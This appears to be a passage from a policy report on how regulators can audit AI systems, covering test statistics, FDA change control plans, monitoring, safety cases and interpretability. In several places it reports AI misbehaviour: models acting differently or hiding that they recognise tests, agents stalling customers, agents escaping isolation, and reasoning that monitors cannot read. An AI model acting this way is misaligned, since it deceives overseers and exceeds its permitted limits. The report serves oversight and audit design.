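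If one group is too small for the data to settle the question, the regulator should be willing to report that. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for deciding whether to correct the system, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing. In their simulations, the rule reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2 per cent compared with acting on the size of the gap alone.

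A regulator that suspects altered answers should demand the raw score for every query. It could also send an official to watch the company re-run about 100 old applications. If the new answers differ from the original decisions without a good explanation, it may be worth paying a specialist to examine the model's internals. Casper and colleagues describe a way to do this in which the auditor writes the tests and the company runs them on its own computers, so the company doesn't have to hand over the model's weights.

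A consumer regulator usually does not need to know whether a chatbot's false statement was a lie or a mistake. If a bank's chatbot tells customers that they cannot get a refund when they can, the harm is the same either way. The regulator needs only the text of a sample of conversations to compare with the bank's published terms.

Lie detection matters more when nobody can easily check the truth, such as when a developer asks a model whether it has tampered with a test. The regulator could then request word probabilities and data from one hidden layer near the output for a few hundred conversations. It would also need examples of the kind of lie it is worried about, which a public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could prepare for several regulators. Because the probes did badly on unfamiliar lies, a high score should prompt an investigation but not count as proof.

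A search for hidden objectives is the hardest of these audits to do cheaply, so it makes sense for a regulator to reserve it for a few powerful models and hire specialists to do it. The specialists should get the training data, the developer's own test results and permission to query the model in unusual ways. The regulator should require them to state in their report what access they had, as Casper and colleagues recommend. METR disclosed its access in this way after the Hugging Face incident.

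## What an audit can show when a system's behaviour cannot be specified in advance

A tax calculator has one correct output for every valid input. If the law charges nothing on the first $10,000 of income and 20 per cent on the rest, someone who earns $35,000 owes $5,000. An auditor can write down the whole rule before examining the software.

Suppose a bank gives an AI agent access to its customer records, email and refund system, and tells it to "resolve the customer's complaint". A customer objects to a $35 late fee because they sent the payment on the due date, but it took two days to arrive. The agent could refund the fee, refund half of it, explain the rule or pass the case to a person. Two experienced complaints managers might disagree about which is best.

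The bank can state part of what it wants. The agent must never reveal another customer's data, refund more than the customer paid or promise something the bank's terms rule out. An auditor can check all three rules against the logs. But an agent could obey them all and still treat customers badly, for instance by asking polite questions until they abandon their complaints. If the bank counts closed complaints as successes, these abandoned complaints will improve its figures.

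### Why tests cover so little

A tax calculator has a vast number of possible inputs, but an auditor can work out from the tax rule which ones to try. If the rule changes at $10,000, testing incomes of $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001, plus a few others, will catch most mistakes. A 100-word complaint that uses a vocabulary of only 1,000 words could take 10^300 forms. Most would be nonsense, but far too many sensible ones remain to test. An agent that handles one complaint well may also mishandle a slightly reworded version.

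The same message can also get different answers, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Varying the wording of an apology does no harm, but customers whose cases are identical should probably get the same refund.

Tools and surroundings also affect the result. If the refund system responds slowly and the agent tries again, the bank may pay twice, and testing the language model alone would not reveal the problem. Davis and colleagues compare such failures to the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training to counter its errors. Davis and colleagues also cite a count of measures for responsible AI, in which 57.3 per cent examined the model and only 3 per cent the full system.

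The system also changes after the audit. The bank may edit the agent's instructions or connect a new tool, and its supplier may replace the model. US bank regulators gave the speed of change as a reason for leaving generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk. A supplier can also withdraw a model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. A firm in that position might switch to another model overnight, and an audit of the old model would provide little evidence about the new one.

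An AI system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, so even a careful test may not show how it behaves in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose an auditor runs n tests and the agent fails none of them. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time:

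(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a system passes all n tests, an auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean tests | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures a day, at a million decisions a day |
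|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. One failure in 30,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 1 in 6,300, or 158 failures a day.

Reading 30,000 test transcripts at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. If the judge misses one failure in five, at random, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.8n), and 30,000 clean results are consistent with a rate of up to 1 in 8,000. A second judge may help less than expected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites research, mostly in preprints, that found judges from different model families share errors.

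The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet. Suppose the bank tests its agent on 30,000 old complaints, all of them emails, and the agent handles every one correctly. After launch, 5 per cent of complaints arrive as error-filled transcripts of phone calls, and the agent mishandles one in 50 of those. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit the tests seemed to support.

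The bank also learns much less if it makes its 30,000 tests by rewording 300 complaints 100 times each than if it uses 30,000 separate complaints, because the reworded tests resemble one another. Criminals add a further difficulty because they do not send random messages. Someone who finds the one wording in a million that gets an undeserved refund will send it again.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 AI models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, 544 in all. They asked each model every question six times, without giving it tools. From the results they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each,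 for 16 correct answers in total.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Each answered at least one version correctly in every set, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Even that perfect score is limited evidence, because it rests on 136 sets. Kelly and colleagues put the lower end of its 95 per cent interval at 97.3 per cent, close to what the rule of three would give.

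The top five models were right 96.9 per cent of the time on average. If errors had been independent, a model with that accuracy would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered. A model that got a question wrong once tended to get it wrong again. But failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, but the models had little trouble with the other three.

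An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend more of it on new questions, including close variants, than on repeating old ones. A single accuracy figure can also mislead a regulator comparing products. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on the consistency measure.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. The exam also does not show that people would be more reliable. People who tried the original version of each question were right 91 per cent of the time, less often than the best models, and the researchers did not test whether people answered consistently. Each question also needs only one answer, while an agent may have to get many steps right. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the whole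 task succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can examine every possible program and always report correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. This limits how far auditors can replace sampling with software that reads an agent's code and proves it will never misbehave.

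No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would ever pay an unauthorised refund. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P that has nothing to do with refunds, we could write a new program that runs P and then pays an unauthorised refund. The new program pays the refund only if P eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P.

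The theorem does not prevent anyone from checking a particular system. If the agent can pay refunds only through a short piece of ordinary code that rejects anything above $100, an engineer can prove that no refund will exceed $100, whatever the language model writes. A checker can also return "don't know" in hard cases, and a regulator could accept only designs for which the checker returns a definite answer.

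Rice's theorem also applies to conventional software, but it does not make tax calculators impossible to audit. It also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The complaints agent poses a more basic problem because the bank has no exact definition of a fairly resolved complaint, which even a perfect checker would need.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to deal with software that changes after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The agency generally requires another submission when a manufacturer needs to change a device, so a developer that retrains its software every few months would spend much of its time applying for permission.

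In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in its original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan could cover changes to software that flags suspected brain bleeds on hospital scans, for example, so that a radiologist reads those scans first. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI software, issued on 4 December 2024 and updated in 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts.

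| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the software to read scans from two more makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks | Test on 300 new scans that show bleeds; the 95% interval for the share found must lie wholly above 90% |
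| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining might make the software worse on the old scanners, so test those again too |

If the retrained software finds 282 of the 300 bleeds, or 94 per cent, the confidence interval starts at about 91 per cent and the manufacturer can release it. If the software finds 276, or 92 per cent, the interval starts below 90 per cent and the manufacturer cannot release it. A complete plan would also limit false alarms. The manufacturer could not use this plan to make the software look for tumours, because the FDA never reviewed that use.

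*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the guidance calls for manufacturers to keep test data separate from development and to justify the standard they use for correct answers. Separation matters because a version that truly finds only 90 per cent of bleeds still has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer tried 20 such versions on separate samples, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed.

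The plan saves work because the regulator's reviewers assess one procedure instead of every update. A statistician and a clinician need to judge whether 300 scans and a 90 per cent pass mark are adequate. A generalist inspector can then check much of the manufacturer's compliance by comparing the test records and release dates with the plan.

Unlike most regulators in this report's cases, the FDA employs many engineers, statisticians and doctors, but it has had staffing problems too. According to Citeline's *Future PCCP Training Coming In Finalized Documents, FDA DHCoE Deputy Director Says*, an agency official said staff needed more training to apply predetermined change control plans consistently. In April 2025 the agency cut about 3,500 jobs, including about 200 in its device centre, where the cuts reportedly affected administrative workers but not reviewers.

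### Why generative devices strain the scheme

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the existing scheme works because most authorised devices use fixed algorithms that reviewers can examine. The scan software answers one question about one kind of image, so a pass mark makes sense. A chatbot that advises people with chest pain could receive almost any message and give almost any reply.

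In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the document as a discussion paper that does not change policy. DHInsights quotes the document's warning that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate. One reason is that a chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes the FDA's concern that a chatbot may become more directive over several exchanges, which a test of its first reply would miss. A chatbot can also do harm by sending either too many people to hospital or too few.

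A change control plan is harder to write for AI agents that keep changing themselves in use. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) contrasts these agents with the frozen product that approval was designed for. A manufacturer can describe a retraining run it has planned, but it cannot list the changes that the software will make to itself later. The manufacturer could still set tests that every new version must pass, but the question of what those tests should require would remain.

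The discussion paper suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. A device would first take standard tests, then have to perform well in clinical conditions. For example, a hospital could run it on real cases without letting anyone act on its output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) objects that the paper does not explain how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for products whose outputs vary, and argues that this question should come first. It should, because reviewers cannot decide how many cases a trial needs until they know what counts as a failure.

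The comparison with doctors has another weakness. An examiner who asks a medical student about one case of chest pain can reasonably assume that the student will cope with a slightly different one, but the results from *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that this assumption is less safe for AI models. The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists.

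### Limiting what the agent may do

A firm can avoid part of the specification problem by restricting an agent's actions. The bank may be unable to define a good answer to every complaint, but it can limit refunds to $100 each and $50,000 per day, and allow payments only to the customer's original account. The refund system then has a correct response to each payment the agent attempts, just as the tax calculator has a correct answer to each calculation.

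A generalist can check an agent's limits and who may change them, as with an agent that pays invoices. The OCC's ranking by consequences helps show where those limits matter most. Testing whether an agent can get around its limits takes an engineer. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents got around theirs before the attack on Hugging Face.

Limits also make an agent less useful, and they do not cover everything it says. For example, a refund cap does not help a customer if the agent wrongly tells them that no refund is due.

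### Monitoring and incident reports

Monitoring provides evidence that tests before launch cannot, because its cases come from real use. If reviewers check a random sample of 3,000 of last month's complaints, including phone transcripts, and find no failures, the failure rate for that month was probably below 1 in 1,000. A complaints specialist can judge the cases, but a statistician should design the sample and an engineer should confirm that the logs are complete.

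Automatic monitors can check every decision, but they produce many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and 100 are failures. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good decisions will raise about 10,090 alarms, of which only 90 are real. Reviewing all the alarms, at two minutes each, would take 42 people working full time. A regulator therefore needs someone who will ask for the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate, and find out what happens to the alarms.

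The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their "efficacy and limits are poorly understood", and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Records of actions, such as payments, do not depend on written reasoning, so a regulator with few engineers should ask for those first.

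Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about generative devices in return for more monitoring after they reach the market. There is a good argument for this, because no affordable trial would reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. But patients bear the risk until someone notices the problem. Lenz observes that the agency has allowed for this kind of exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Whether the exchange is a good one also depends on who does the monitoring. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on updates from the companies. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet that suppliers do not always keep their products working well.

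Incident reports are cheaper to collect. The FDA already keeps a database of reports about medical devices, while the new state laws for frontier developers cover only very serious incidents. Generalists can sort and follow up reports, but they need usage figures to interpret them. Twelve reports about one agent and four about another don't show that the first is less reliable if it handled ten times as many cases. Reports also miss failures that nobody recognises, such as an unpaid refund that the customer never learned they were owed.

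### Auditing again after a change

A regulator can require a new audit whenever a firm changes the model, adds a tool, widens the agent's permissions or offers it to a new group of customers. A generalist can enforce most of this by comparing the version number and list of tools in the last audit report with those in use, but an engineer has to decide which old results still apply. A new email template probably affects few of them, whereas a new language model could affect them all.

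Firms may not know that a change has happened. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, another law firm's summary, notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the general-purpose model their product is built on as well as their own software. The bank could run the same 500 test complaints every night and investigate if the results shift. It should keep other tests in reserve, because developers will tend to fix whatever the nightly set reveals.

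Frequent updates make full audits expensive. Repeating a 30,000-test audit each time an agent changes would take 1.56 million tests a year if it changed weekly. Statisticians are working on guarantees that still hold after such changes. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) sets out to control the rate of false positives for an AI analyst whose method keeps changing. That analyst can only reject a hypothesis, retain it or refer the study to a human expert. The complaints agent is not limited to a short list of decisions, although its payments could be treated in a similar way.

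### Safety cases

A regulator can also require the firm to submit a safety case, which is an argument that its system is safe enough. The firm breaks that claim into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people.

The bank might claim that wrong refunds cannot cost it more than $50,000 a day. It would have to show that the agent can pay customers only through the refund system, that the system stops at the daily limit, and that only two named managers can raise the limit. The evidence could be a list of permissions, test results and an access log. The conclusion depends on all three claims, so if each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that the argument fails could be as high as 15 per cent.

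This format suits behaviour that nobody can fully specify, because the firm has to say which harms it has ruled out and why. It also puts the burden of proof on the firm. A lawyer or accountant can follow the argument and notice that the access log is missing, but noticing a missing claim takes more expertise. For example, the argument might cover refunds but overlook a second tool that lets the agent cancel customers' debts, which also costs the bank money.

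A poor safety case can create false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed serious dangers. A regulator that accepts safety cases needs at least one specialist whose job is to look for flaws in the argument.

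### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. If they could reliably show why an agent acted as it did, an auditor would depend less on samples of its behaviour, but complete explanations have proved difficult to produce. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey explained on 3 December 2026, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour.

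One of the more promising methods turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives the numbers from one point in the model's calculations and writes a description of them. The second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, so a more accurate reconstruction means that the description contains more information about them.

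Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. In a separate exercise, AI investigators had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Investigators using the method did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

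The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are true or clear, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey considers such tools useful enough to underlie monitors that Anthropic already runs, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in its own tools working.

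Inspecting internals demands more from a regulator than the other approaches, because it needs white-box access, computing power and researchers who know how the tools fail. Earlier tools produced output that only specialists could interpret. The new one produces sentences that any official can read, but an official may believe a fluent description without being able to check it. If a description suggests that the complaints agent stalls customers on purpose, the official should read more transcripts to look for that pattern.
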